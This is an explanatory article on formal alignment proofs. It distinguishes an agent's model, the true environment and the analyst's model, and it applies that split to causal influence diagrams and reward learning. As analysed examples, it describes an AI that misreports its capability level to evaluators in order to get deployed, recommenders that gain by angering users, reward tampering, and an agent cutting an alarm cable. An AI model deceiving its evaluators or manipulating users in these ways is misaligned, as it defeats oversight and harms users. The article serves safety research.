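# Separating the agent's model from the true environment in formal alignment arguments

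## What is the difference between an agent's model and its environment?

AI alignment is the study of how to build artificial intelligence systems that do what people intend. Some researchers in the field define a simplified agent (a system that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective) and a simplified world for it to act in, then prove what the agent will do, such as whether it will tamper with its reward or resist a shutdown. The probabilities used in these proofs can describe either what the agent predicts will follow from its actions, which is the agent's model, or what does follow, which is the environment.

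In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) gives an example of an agent whose model differs from its environment. A drone has the harmless goal of delivering a pizza, but its map mislabels a highway as the delivery address, so it sets the pizza down in traffic. The drone's planning is sound given its map. Someone could correctly prove that it picks the route it rates most likely to succeed, but the proof would not show that the drivers are safe.

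### Agents and decision processes

Most of the proofs use the same few concepts. An expected-utility agent assigns a number, called the utility, to each possible outcome and picks the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. A policy is a rule that takes what the agent has seen so far and returns an action, or probabilities over actions.

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard description of a world in which an agent acts step by step. At each step, a transition function $T$ gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and the agent's action, and a reward function gives a numerical reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around, and the reward is the number of diamonds in a goal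 area minus the number of rocks. Under partial observability, the agent gets only a noisy or incomplete observation of the state, so it has to keep a probability distribution over the states the world might be in.

The usual definition of an MDP contains one transition function, $T$. The environment changes according to $T$, and the agent that solves the MDP also plans with $T$. This is harmless when computing a good policy from a known $T$, but it can mislead someone trying to infer what a real machine will do.

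### Three distributions

Keeping things straight takes three distributions. Write $P_A$ for the agent's model, the probabilities the agent uses to predict the results of its actions. Write $P_E$ for the environment, the probabilities with which results in fact follow those actions. And write $P_M$ for the analyst's model, the description of agent and world that the person doing the proof has put on paper. For a policy $\pi$ and a utility function $u$ over complete histories $\tau$, each distribution gives its own expected value:

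$$V_A(\pi)=\sum_\tau P_A(\tau\mid\pi)\,u(\tau),\quad V_E(\pi)=\sum_\tau P_E(\tau\mid\pi)\,u(\tau),\quad V_M(\pi)=\sum_\tau P_M(\tau\mid\pi)\,u(\tau).$$

The agent chooses the policy that maximizes $V_A$. On average, it gets that policy's $V_E$. $V_M$ is the analyst's calculation, which may match $V_A$, $V_E$, or neither.

Suppose an agent has two actions, and success is worth 1 and failure 0.

| Action | Chance of success in the agent's model ($P_A$) | Chance of success in the environment ($P_E$) |
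|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| b | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The agent picks a, expecting 0.9, and gets 0.4, so its disappointment is 0.5. Action b would have given 0.6, so the agent's loss against the best choice is 0.2. An agent can be disappointed without any loss. If the true chance for a had been 0.7, the model would still have been wrong and the agent still disappointed, but a would have been the best choice and the loss would have been zero.

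It helps to see where the 0.2 comes from:

$$V_E(b)-V_E(a)=[V_E(b)-V_A(b)]+[V_A(b)-V_A(a)]+[V_A(a)-V_E(a)]=0-0.3+0.5=0.2.$$

The agent's rationality constrains only the middle bracket, which cannot be positive if a is optimal under $P_A$. The outer brackets measure differences between the model and the world, and the agent can reason flawlessly from its model without reducing either.

The analyst can also be right about the environment but wrong about the agent. Suppose the analyst has measured both actions correctly, so that $P_M$ equals $P_E$, and predicts that a rational agent will choose b, but the agent chooses a.

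An agent can reason well and still have a $P_A$ that differs from $P_E$. *Generating New Beliefs From Old* (2013) gives the example of a traveller who assigns probability 0.2 to warm weather in New York. The weather there is either warm or not, but the 0.2 is harder to call correct or incorrect, since it may be the best estimate given the traveller's evidence. Readers who doubt that the world has true probabilities can take $P_E$ to be deterministic, with every probability either 0 or 1, and still distinguish it from $P_A$.

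$P_M$ is itself ambiguous, because a model can be either a theory or a specification. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) illustrates the difference with a model of a game in which a player throws two dice and adds them up. Suppose someone observes two ones and a score of 12. If the model is a theory of the game, the theory is false, but if it is a specification, the player has made a mistake. Alignment proofs often use one $P_M$ as both a theory of the world and a specification of the agent's planner.

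### Hutter's two symbols

One line of work has kept the two apart from the start. Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, writes $\mu$ for the true environment, which the agent does not know, and $\xi$ for the mixture of environments that the agent uses in its place. The agent starts with a class $\mathcal M$ of candidate environments and gives each candidate $\nu$ a positive weight $w_\nu$, with the weights summing to 1. These weights are the prior, the agent's probabilities over environments before it has observed anything. The mixture is their weighted average. For actions $y$ and observations $x$,

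$$\xi(x_{1:m}\mid y_{1:m})=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal M}w_\nu\,\nu(x_{1:m}\mid y_{1:m}).$$

After a history $h$ of actions and observations, Bayes' rule replaces each weight $w_\nu$ by $w_\nu\,\nu(h)/\xi(h)$. Candidates that predicted the history well gain weight, and the agent predicts the next observation with the new weights.

Suppose the agent now considers two candidates, one in which action a succeeds with chance 0.9 and one in which it succeeds with chance 0.4. With equal weights, the chance of success under $\xi$ is 0.65. The agent tries a and fails, so the weights become 1/7 and 6/7. The chance under $\xi$ drops to about 0.47, while the chance under $\mu$ stays at 0.4.

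So $\mu$ is $P_E$ and $\xi$ is $P_A$. Hutter writes the value of a policy $p$ in an environment $\rho$ as $V^p_\rho$, which makes it easy to compare one policy's value in two environments. If $p^\xi$ is the best policy under the mixture, the agent expects $V^{p^\xi}_\xi$ and gets $V^{p^\xi}_\mu$. The most any policy could get is $V^*_\mu$. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) uses this notation to compare AI$\mu$, which knows the true environment from the beginning, with AI$\xi$, which has only the mixture. The construction is still in use, for example in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025).

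Hutter assumes that $\mu$ is somewhere in $\mathcal M$, and so has positive weight. This is realizability. It buys something definite. Since $\xi$ contains $\mu$ with weight $w_\mu$, any event $B$ under a fixed policy satisfies

$$P_E(B)\le \frac{P_A(B)}{w_\mu}.$$

If an agent gave the true environment some prior weight, there is a limit to how much it can underestimate the chance of a disaster. This limit is often weak, though. If the agent puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in 10,000 and gave the true environment a prior weight of 1 in 1,000, the real chance could be as high as 1 in 10. With a prior weight of 1 in 20,000, the upper bound on the real chance exceeds 1, so it is uninformative.

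Misspecification means that no hypothesis the agent can represent matches the environment. The bound then no longer applies, because there is no $w_\mu$ to divide by. If the agent in the table can represent only the hypothesis that action a succeeds with chance 0.9, it will keep that estimate no matter how many times a fails. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) acknowledges that Bayesian agents typically work well only if the true environment is in their hypothesis class. Even with realizability, whether experience closes the gap between the agent's model and the environment depends on which actions the agent tries.

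### How arguments merge the two

Alignment arguments fail to separate the agent's model from its environment in four ways. They use one symbol for both distributions, assume that the agent knows its environment, define a safety property relative to a prior and then treat it as a fact about the world, or treat the analyst's diagram as the agent's beliefs.

The most common approach uses a single symbol for both the agent's model and the environment. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) represents an agent's decisions, chance events and utilities as a graph. The probabilities $P$ attached to the graph, together with a policy, give one joint distribution, and the optimal policy has the highest expected utility under it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the same setup with the symbol $\mathbf{Pr}_{\mathcal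 M}$. The agent therefore maximizes expected utility under the same distribution that describes what happens after it acts. This keeps the notation simple, and many results proved this way are sound, but the notation doesn't show which steps would fail if there were two distributions. It is also possible to keep the two separate. In *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a true causal model produces the outcomes in each period, while the agent holds and revises beliefs about what that model is.

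The word "optimal" usually introduces the assumption that the agent knows its environment. Everitt, Ortega and their co-authors write in an appendix that by letting the agent choose a policy that optimizes its value, they implicitly assume it knows the probabilities. They add that this is less restrictive than it looks, because the analyst can always add a hidden variable $\Theta$ that represents the unknown probabilities, give it a prior, and let the agent reason about it. This does allow for an uncertain agent, but $V_E$ is still missing from the calculation. Every expectation in the enlarged model is an average over the prior on $\Theta$, so it is a value of the $\xi$ kind, whereas the real world has one particular value of $\Theta$, if it has any.

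Economists deliberately made the same assumption and called it rational expectations. Sargent (2008) explained that the concept "equates all subjective distributions with an objective distribution", so agents' beliefs are no longer separate components of the theory. Sargent also distinguished two logically separate steps. The theorist first equates the agents' distributions with the model's own ($P_A=P_M$), then equates the model's distribution with the one that generates the data ($P_M=P_E$). Alignment researchers tend to take both steps at once without mentioning either. In a July 2026 lecture, summarized in NTU Singapore's *Rational Expectations, World Models, and the Future of AI* (2026), Sargent described the assumption as a technical device for building models that run on a computer, and denied that it was a claim about human psychology.

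Mistakes involving definitions relative to a prior are subtler, because the definition itself can be sound. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn what to value while they act. It defines two desirable properties of the learning process, "uninfluenceable" and "unriggable", both relative to a prior $\xi$. A process is unriggable if the agent's choice of policy makes no difference, in expectation under $\xi$, to the reward function it will learn. It is a mistake to then omit $\xi$ and call the process unriggable without qualification, because the same process can meet the definition under one prior and fail it under another.

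Treating an analyst's diagram as the agent's beliefs can produce a wrong prediction. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) gives an example. A human is testing whether an AI system reports its capability level honestly. The human can see the true level, which is high with probability 0.1, and will deploy the system only if its report is true. The system gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 otherwise. An analyst who diagrams this situation and assumes the system sees it the same way will predict honest reports. But the system believes it is being tested for dangerous capabilities by a human who cannot see the level and wants it to be low. It therefore always reports "low" and expects a payoff of 1. Its average payoff is actually 0.8, because the human refuses to deploy it when its capability is high, whereas honest reports would have earned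 it 1.

Foxabbott and his co-authors say in a footnote that their "ground truth" diagram can be read as the outside modeller's subjective beliefs. This applies well beyond their example, because the diagram on the page is always $P_M$. Anyone who says it matches $P_E$ is making a further claim, which is different from the claim that it matches $P_A$.

### Rewriting a proof with separate symbols

A simple check for all four is to replace every probability in the proof with either $P_A$ or $P_E$ and see which steps still follow. In a common form of argument, an agent maximizes expected utility under $P$, and disabling the alarm does not raise expected utility under $P$. So the agent has no reason to disable the alarm, and therefore the alarm will keep working.

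The agent can only maximize over its own predictions, so the $P$ in the premises is $P_A$. It follows that the agent has no reason to disable the alarm. But whether the alarm keeps working depends on $P_E$, which appears in no earlier line, so the last step is invalid. The proof needs another premise, for instance that none of the actions the agent is likely to choose would in fact break the alarm.

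Even when an agent's model is perfect, showing that the agent has no reason to do X does not show that X will not happen. If an agent's objective gives an alarm no weight and the shortest route runs over the alarm's cable, the agent will knowingly cut the cable. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) discuss this problem in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, where they train agents to have no incentive to control some "delicate" part of the world, such as a user's political beliefs. Such an agent may still affect the delicate part systematically as a side effect of pursuing something else. Their method therefore also requires what they call stability, meaning that undirected influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives random fumbling, or even use as a mallet. Finding a natural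 behaviour that ends badly shows that a system is unstable, but they describe proving stability as an open challenge.

An agent with a wrong model may also fail to foresee X at all. The pizza drone blocks traffic even though it has no reason to. It also fails to deliver the pizza despite having every reason to, so the inference from an agent's reasons to its actions fails in both directions.

The check can find deliberate differences between the model and the environment as well as mistakes. Holtman proposes agents that work out the best action in a "planning world", a model that deliberately differs from reality, and then perform that action in the real world. Holtman draws a separate diagram for each world and labels every variable with its diagram's name as a subscript to keep the two distinct. For such an agent, the difference between $P_A$ and $P_E$ is the safety mechanism. A result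 about the planning world shows what the agent will choose, but showing what that choice does in the real world requires a second argument.

### Agents inside their environment

All of this assumes a clear boundary between agent and environment, with actions crossing it one way and observations the other. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that real agents have no such boundary. It contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game from outside and can hold every possible version of the game in his head, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Emmy is smaller than her world and made of the same parts. She cannot store an exact model of it, because the model would have to include her, so realizability fails. The paper adds that without realizability, her probabilities may never settle or be well calibrated, and she may not be able to identify what causes what.

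Emmy's predictions are also part of the world they describe. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping a road that is still being built, when the builders will see the map and build the road so as to prove it wrong. In such a case $P_E$ depends on $P_A$, so nobody can specify the environment first and then check how well the model fits it. The expression $P_E(\text{result}\mid\text{action})$ is also harder to define, because Emmy's action is an event in the world rather than an input from outside. The model and the environment still differ, just as the route on the map differs from the one the builders follow. Some of an embedded agent's predictions turn out false, and a proof that uses one distribution for both predictions and results assumes that none do.

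## Do causal influence diagrams describe the world or the agent's beliefs?

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of a decision problem. Square nodes stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the utilities it tries to maximize, and circles, called chance nodes, for everything else. The arrows never form a loop. An arrow into a circle or a diamond means causal influence. An arrow into a square, called an information link and usually drawn dotted, means that when the agent decides, it knows the value of the node the arrow comes from.

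*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a system that picks posts to show a user and tries to maximize clicks. In the diagram, the user's original opinions influence a model of those opinions, and an information link runs from this model to the choice of posts. The posts influence the user's later opinions. The posts and these later opinions both influence the clicks, which are the utility.

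The graph contains no probabilities. To get them, the analyst has to supply a rule for each circle and diamond that determines its value from the nodes that point to it and some independent noise. These rules and the agent's policy together fix the joint distribution. An analyst can therefore get the probabilities right and the arrows wrong, or the other way round.

### The path criterion

The recommender's designers want clicks, but they don't want the system to get them by making users angrier or more extreme. They need to know whether it has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions, meaning a reason to influence them because doing so raises its utility. Everitt and his co-authors define this with a counterfactual. Let $\mathrm{pa}^D$ be what the agent observes when it decides, and let $\mathcal U_{X_d}$ be the utility it would get if the variable $X$ took the value it would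 have had under some decision $d$, while everything else responded to the decision the agent actually made. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

$$\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[\mathcal U_{X_d}\mid \mathrm{pa}^D]\neq \mathbb E_{\pi^*}[\mathcal U\mid \mathrm{pa}^D].$$

Suppose inflammatory posts make users angry, and angry users click with probability 0.8 and calm users with probability 0.5, whatever the post. The best policy for getting clicks is to show inflammatory posts. If a user saw those posts but had the mood that calm posts would have produced, the probability of a click would fall from 0.8 to 0.5. The system therefore gains clicks through its effect on the user's mood, so it has a control incentive on that mood.

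By the path criterion, a CID with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility, so checking for this requires no numbers. If there is no such path, either the decision cannot change $X$ or $X$ cannot change the utility, so swapping $X$ for $X_d$ makes no difference. If there is a path, some choice of numbers produces an incentive, for instance one where each node on the path copies the node before it.

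Saying that a diagram "admits" an incentive means only that the incentive is possible, because the parameter values may make the influence along the path zero. In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues say that a diagram can establish the absence of instrumental goals but never their presence. Safety arguments that use CIDs therefore depend on which arrows are missing from the diagram.

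*Agent Incentives* proposes removing an arrow from the recommender's diagram by rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones. The predictions come from a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, so the user's later opinions have no path to the utility. This removes the incentive to change those opinions. The posts may still change them as a side effect, which the definition of an incentive excludes by design.

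### Equal probabilities, different incentives

Two causal influence diagrams can give the same probabilities but imply different incentives. Suppose $X$ copies the decision $D$, and the utility $U$ copies $X$, giving the graph $D\to X\to U$. A second diagram has arrows from $D$ to $X$ and from $D$ to $U$, and $U$ copies $D$ directly. For any policy, both diagrams give the same joint distribution over $D$, $X$ and $U$, but only the first has a control incentive on $X$. Everitt and colleagues give a similar pair in the appendix to *Agent Incentives* and conclude that the arrows have to match the real causal structure, a stricter requirement than in earlier definitions of a causal influence diagram.

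So even $P_A=P_E$ does not determine an agent's incentives if the equation covers only the results of the policies now available. Suppose $D\to X\to U$ is the true graph and the agent believes the redrawn graph. It predicts the results of all its current policies correctly, so it loses nothing by its mistake. The error shows up only when its options change. If someone offers it a lever that sets $X$ directly, without changing $D$, it would consider the lever worthless, while an agent with the true graph might pay for it.

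In the meantime the two agents behave identically. A recommender might have learned that inflammatory posts get more clicks without having any concept of opinions. Its model then has no path through opinions, so by the definition it has no incentive to control them. It will still show the inflammatory posts, and users will get just as angry. A missing path in the agent's model shows only that the agent does not choose actions *for the sake of* their effect on $X$, and those actions may still change $X$.

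*Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) surveys economic models of agents who choose using a subjective causal graph that differs from the process generating their data. In a model by Burkovskaya and Starkov, someone who knows the true process makes an agent aware of a variable the agent had neglected. This can reverse the agent's belief about whether education affects salary or salary affects education, so the agent may act differently even though nothing about education or salary has changed.

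### Whose graph has to be right?

If the arrows have to be causally right, it matters whether they describe the environment or the agent's model of it. In the reward-tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues take them to describe the environment. They write that their diagrams encode their own assumptions about the environment's causal relationships, along with limits on the agent's information, so that the analysis reveals "actual means for reward". They expect these means to matter mainly for systems capable enough to use them. They decline to say what sort of agent that takes, but suggest that it might not need advanced causal reasoning, since competence often comes before comprehension.

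*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) says that a causal influence diagram models an agent that "knows" the framework it faces, either because its designers built it for that framework or because it trained for it beforehand. On this account, the same graph has to describe both the environment and the agent's beliefs about it correctly.

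Reading the arrows as facts about the environment is the more careful option, but it yields conclusions about opportunities, and people who use CIDs usually want conclusions about behaviour. If the environment's graph has no path from the decision through $X$ to the utility, the agent cannot gain by changing $X$. It may try anyway, if it believes there is a path. Only a missing path in the agent's own graph shows that it will not try, in the sense of choosing an action for its effect on $X$. The four combinations look like this:

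| | The agent's graph has the path | The agent's graph lacks the path |
|---|---|---|
| **The environment has the path** | A recommender gets a point per click and has learned that angry users click more. It has a reason to make users angry, and doing so pays. | A stock predictor trained on past prices, which its answers could not affect. Traders now act on its answers, so a forecast of collapse could cause one. The predictor does not aim for this. |
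| **The environment lacks the path** | A recommender's score comes from a fixed model of the user's original tastes, but it believes the score counts real clicks. It makes users angry and gains nothing by it. | A recommender has the same fixed scoring model and represents it correctly. Making users angry would gain it nothing, and it has no reason to try. |

The mistaken recommender is a problem for anyone who relies on the environment's graph alone. Suppose the fixed model scores calm posts at 0.5 and inflammatory posts at 0.4, but the agent expects scores of 0.5 and 0.8. It shows the inflammatory posts, gets 0.4, and leaves its users angry. The analyst's proof that manipulation doesn't raise the score is correct, but the agent manipulates its users anyway because it expects a higher score.

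The stock predictor has the opposite problem: it behaves well only because it hasn't learned that its forecasts affect prices. Everitt and colleagues point out that a system trained by supervised learning, where the correct answers are fixed independently of its own, keeps acting *as if* its answers had no effect on the outcome, "whether or not it does". But suppose the developers start training it on prices recorded after traders have acted on its forecasts. It can then learn that forecasting a company's collapse may bankrupt the company and so earn a perfect accuracy score. A more robust fix is a counterfactual oracle, which is rewarded according to what would have happened if nobody had read its answer. This removes the path from its answer to the outcome used to score it, so learning more about traders would not create an incentive to make self-fulfilling forecasts.

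The phrase "the agent's graph" can also be misleading when a system has stopped learning. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* calls the utility of such a system a kind of fiction, since its policy is frozen and it receives no rewards after deployment. The system still acts as if it were maximizing the reward it had in training. An analyst therefore needs the causal structure of the training environment to predict the system's choices, and that of the deployment environment to predict their results. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses CIDs to investigate how a training environment relates to the representation of the world that an agent ends up with.

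Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in *Agent Incentives* that the causal relationships must be known, but they say this is less of a burden than it sounds because many of the relationships follow from how the designers built the agent and its objective. That is reasonable for an arrow such as the one from a click counter to the reward, but much less reassuring for the arrow from posts to opinions, which depends on people. It also doesn't help with the arrows in the agent's own model.

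### Agents defined by how they adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) tries to replace the analyst's assumptions with experiments. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different consequences. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximize profit is an agent, because it would charge something else if it learned that its customers were more sensitive to price.

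Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Going right therefore finds the cheese with probability $0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.7$, and going left with probability 0.3. If an experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, these two results swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will go left.

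To represent this, "Discovering Agents" (Kenton et al.) gives every variable a second node, its mechanism, which holds the rule for how the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of the mouse's decision is its policy, and the mechanism of the cheese is the 0.9 probability. To find out which variables are decisions, the experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed, and checks whether the policy changes. To find out what the mouse wants for its own sake, the experimenter cuts the link between the mouse's position and getting cheese. The mouse then stops responding to how slippery the ice is, which shows that its position was only a means of getting cheese. The paper proves that, under five assumptions, this procedure recovers the correct diagram of decisions and utilities.

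The assumptions require the agent to know a lot. One is that every agent plays optimally after every change of mechanism, so it must somehow find out about the change. Another is that the experimenter can impose any deterministic rule on any variable and the agent will be aware of it. The mouse might become aware through repeated trials, with the experimenter measuring its policy only once learning has settled down. $P_A$ therefore has to change to match $P_E$ after each intervention.

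A mouse might be permanently convinced that the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and that the ice is as slippery as ever. After the cheese moves, this mouse still goes right, expecting to succeed with probability 0.7 but succeeding with probability 0.3. It is rational given its beliefs, but its policy never responds to anything the experimenter does, so the procedure classes it with the rock. The definition picks out systems that are both goal-directed and well informed, so the resulting diagram omits an agent whose false model never updates.

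*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* makes a similar stipulation. It defines an agent as a map from changes in the environment to policies, and calls the agent robustly capable if the policy is optimal after every change. Its example is an AI that answers questions about the weather, scored against readings from a different station, when the wind gauge it relies on jams at "no wind". A robustly capable agent stops trusting the gauge and estimates the wind from its other measurements, but the example specifies that the agent *learns* that the gauge has jammed. (A theorem that Levine presents, which recovers an approximate causal model from an agent's behaviour, likewise has someone tell the agent about each change.)

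Defining agents by adaptation also changes what counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues note that a trained policy usually will not adapt to new consequences once its developers have frozen it, so by their definition it is generally not an agent. The training process is an agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. Similarly, a thermostat is not an agent by itself, but the thermostat and its designers together are. For many present-day systems, asking what the agent knows therefore means asking which consequences could shape the policy during training.

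*Discovering Agents* identifies a problem with the redesigned recommender as well. The diagram with predicted clicks has no path from the user's later opinions to the utility. But suppose the developers fitted the prediction model to past click data, as is common. Those clicks came from users whose opinions had already shifted in response to posts. If people reacted to posts differently, the prediction model would be different, and so would the recommender's policy. By the paper's standard, this dependence between mechanisms, which the original diagram does not show, means the system is influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

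*Agent Incentives* warned that the predictions must not include the effects of opinion change, and suggested training the model on how users respond to posts offered one at a time. But the same diagram fits both the safe and unsafe versions. Kenton and his co-authors conclude that readers can trust an incentive analysis based on the diagram alone only when no non-decision mechanism depends on another mechanism.

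An analyst's conclusions also depend on what they draw as an agent. Actor-critic systems, a standard design in reinforcement learning, have one component (the critic) that predicts how much reward each action will bring and another (the actor) that uses those predictions to choose actions. An analyst who draws only the critic as an agent, with accurate prediction as its utility, finds no incentive to control the reward, which is wrong for the system as a whole. The incentive appears if the analyst draws the actor and critic as a single agent. A node's type also depends on what else is in the diagram. If the analyst leaves out the real utility, the procedure labels the variables that cause it as utilities.

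### The evaluation game

In the evaluation game of Foxabbott and colleagues, an AI system mistakes an honesty test for a test of dangerous capabilities and adapts sensibly to the test it believes it is taking. Capability is high with probability 0.1, and the payoffs are as follows.

| | True game | Game in the AI's model |
|---|---|---|
| What the human sees | The capability level and the report | Only the report |
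| Human's payoff for deploying | 1 if the report is honest, −5 if it is not | 1 if capability is low, −5 if it is high |
| Human's payoff for not deploying | 0 | 0 |
| AI's payoff | 1 if deployed, −1 if not | 1 if deployed, −1 if not |

In the AI's model, if the AI always reports "low", its report carries no information, so the human relies on the prior. Deploying gives the human an expected utility of $0.9\times1+0.1\times(-5)=0.4$ and refusing gives 0, so the human deploys. (The human would refuse if the chance of high capability were above 1/6.) The AI therefore always reports "low" and expects a utility of 1.

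In the true game the human deploys only when the report is true, which happens nine times out of ten. The AI's average payoff is therefore $0.9-0.1=0.8$.

The resulting pair of policies is not an equilibrium of either game. In the true game, the AI would do better by being honest. In the AI's model of the game, the human's behaviour is impossible because it depends on a capability level that the modelled human cannot see. An analyst therefore cannot find this outcome by looking for equilibria in either diagram, and has to work out the AI's policy in the AI's model and then run that policy in the true game.

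Checking for missing paths wouldn't have helped here. With the human's policy held fixed, the AI faces a single decision, and both diagrams have the same path from its report through deployment to its payoff. The AI is right about what it can influence but wrong about how, because the diagrams differ in an information link into the human's decision and in the human's payoffs.

Game theorists usually handle differing beliefs by assuming that everyone started with the same prior and then received different information. That cannot work here, because the AI gives the true game probability zero and would still do so if the other game were real. A shared prior would therefore also have to give the true game probability zero, and then the human could not believe in it either. A hidden variable for the AI's uncertainty can likewise represent an agent that is certain of something false only if the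 prior also excludes the truth.

Foxabbott and his co-authors instead give each agent its own diagram, together with beliefs about the other agents' diagrams, beliefs about those beliefs, and so on. An agent $i$ evaluates a set of policies $\pi$ by averaging over the diagrams $S$ that it considers possible:

$$V_i(\pi)=\sum_S P_i(S)\,\mathbb E_S[U_i\mid\pi].$$

The true diagram has no special place in this sum. It enters only when the analyst calculates what the policies actually produce.

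The usual equilibrium concept is too permissive for such games. The human is certain that the AI's version of the game is false, so any behaviour in that version, even random behaviour, counts as a best response. The AI would then have to expect random behaviour from a human it considers rational. The paper's alternative cuts off the chain of beliefs at a finite depth and works upwards from there. The AI supposes that the human expects honest reports and will deploy on a report of "low". It therefore always reports "low". The human, who knows about the AI's mistake, anticipates this and deploys only when the report is true.

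The 0.8 is only as accurate as the diagram it comes from. According to the paper's footnote, the "ground truth" diagram may represent only the modeller's beliefs, in which case 0.8 is a value under $P_M$. If the probability of high capability is $p$, the AI's average payoff is $1-2p$. If $p$ is actually 0.3, the AI averages 0.4, and the analyst has overestimated its payoff as well.

### Separate diagrams for choosing and acting

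A causal influence diagram can separate the agent's model from the environment by including the model as a variable. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) adds a node $M$ that contains the agent's subjective model of the reality it belongs to. The expected utility of an action $a$ is then $\mathbb E(U(a))$ in reality and $\mathbb E(U(a);M)$ according to the agent. Arrows into $M$ show what influences the agent's beliefs. In the smoking lesion problem, a standard puzzle where a lesion may affect both a person's smoking and their health, the paper draws no arrow from the lesion to $M$, which makes explicit the assumption that the lesion does not affect the person's beliefs.

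Holtman uses two diagrams. The learning world is where the agent acts. Its states change according to a transition function $T$, and the agent keeps a record $o$ of every transition it has seen. A learning system $\mathcal L$ turns the record into a prediction function $L=\mathcal L(o)$, which is supposed to approximate $T$. The planning world is a separate diagram that starts from the current state $s$ and changes according to $L$. It contains the reward function, and it defines the policy $\pi^*_p$ that maximizes expected reward within it. An agent definition links the two:

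$$\pi(o,s)=\pi^*_p(s),\qquad L=\mathcal L(o).$$

At each step, the agent updates $L$, computes the best policy in the planning world, and takes that policy's action in the learning world. So $T$ gives $P_E$ and $L$ gives $P_A$. If the learning system were perfect from the start, $L$ would equal $T$ and the agent would be the optimal agent of a single CID. Holtman considers perfect learning generally impossible in complex real environments and asks only for $L\approx T$, with how close is close enough depending on the application. A benchmark score could serve as the standard, but a model with a good score might still be wrong about the consequence that matters for safety.

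With separate diagrams, a designer can deliberately leave a path out of the planning world. One of Holtman's agents acts indefinitely but plans only $N$ steps ahead. Its planning diagram stops after $N$ steps, so no path leads from an action to a later reward, and the agent will not develop new capabilities that would increase reward only after those steps. Like the stock predictor, this agent plans with a path missing, but by design rather than through ignorance. More experience improves $L$ but does not add the missing steps to the diagram.

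None of this removes anything from the learning world, where the agent's actions still have effects after $N$ steps, whether or not it plans for them. Some agents also take occasional random actions to learn more about their environment. These actions bypass the planning world, so a path missing there does not limit them.

Holtman also uses the two diagrams to show what is wrong with the argument that a sufficiently intelligent agent will learn to remove its built-in safety mechanisms because it wants reward and they get in the way. The argument treats the planning-world agent and the learning-world agent as the same agent. Only the planning-world agent has the reward function, and Holtman leaves the mechanisms out of its world. If the learning-world agent must have a reward function too, Holtman suggests one that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent's action matches its policy. Whether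 that policy happens to damage the mechanisms depends on $T$.

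## Is a reward-learning process safe from manipulation in fact, or only according to the agent's prior?

In the examples so far, designers chose the agent's objective before it acted. Because it is hard to write down an objective that captures what people want, many designs instead have the agent learn its reward function from people, for instance by asking them questions or watching what they do. If the agent acts while it is still learning, its actions can affect what it learns. An agent that would get more reward from an easy task than from a hard one then has a reason to gather evidence in a way that favours the easy task. Armstrong and colleagues proposed two properties, uninfluenceable and unriggable, to rule this out.

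### Uninfluenceable and unriggable learning

A history $h_m$ of $m$ actions and observations is complete when it reaches the final length $n$. A reward function $R$ assigns a number to each complete history. A learning process $\rho$ assigns each complete history a probability distribution over reward functions, written $P(R\mid h_n,\rho)$. This definition allows any rule for choosing a reward function based on a complete history, even one that chooses whatever reward function the agent wrote on a whiteboard.

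Under the agent's prior $\xi$, the value of a policy $\pi$ is now

$$V_A(\pi)=\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid\pi,\xi)\sum_R P(R\mid h_n,\rho)\,R(h_n).$$

The history here determines both which reward function applies and how well the agent did by it, so the agent can raise its value either by performing better or by getting a reward function that is easier to satisfy.

A learning process is uninfluenceable for $\xi$ if there is a rule $\eta$ that assigns reward functions to environments such that, for every $R$ and every complete history,

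$$P(R\mid h_n,\rho)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h_n,\xi).$$

The right reward function is then a fact about the environment, and the agent finds it out by ordinary Bayesian updating.

Unriggability is weaker. Let $e_\rho(h_n)=\sum_R P(R\mid h_n,\rho)\,R$ be the average reward function after a history. The process is unriggable for $\xi$ if, from every partial history $h_m$, the expectation

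$$\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\,e_\rho(h_n)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. The agent therefore cannot expect to push the result in any direction. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because a Bayesian agent's expected future beliefs about the environment equal its present ones, whatever it plans to do. The converse is false.

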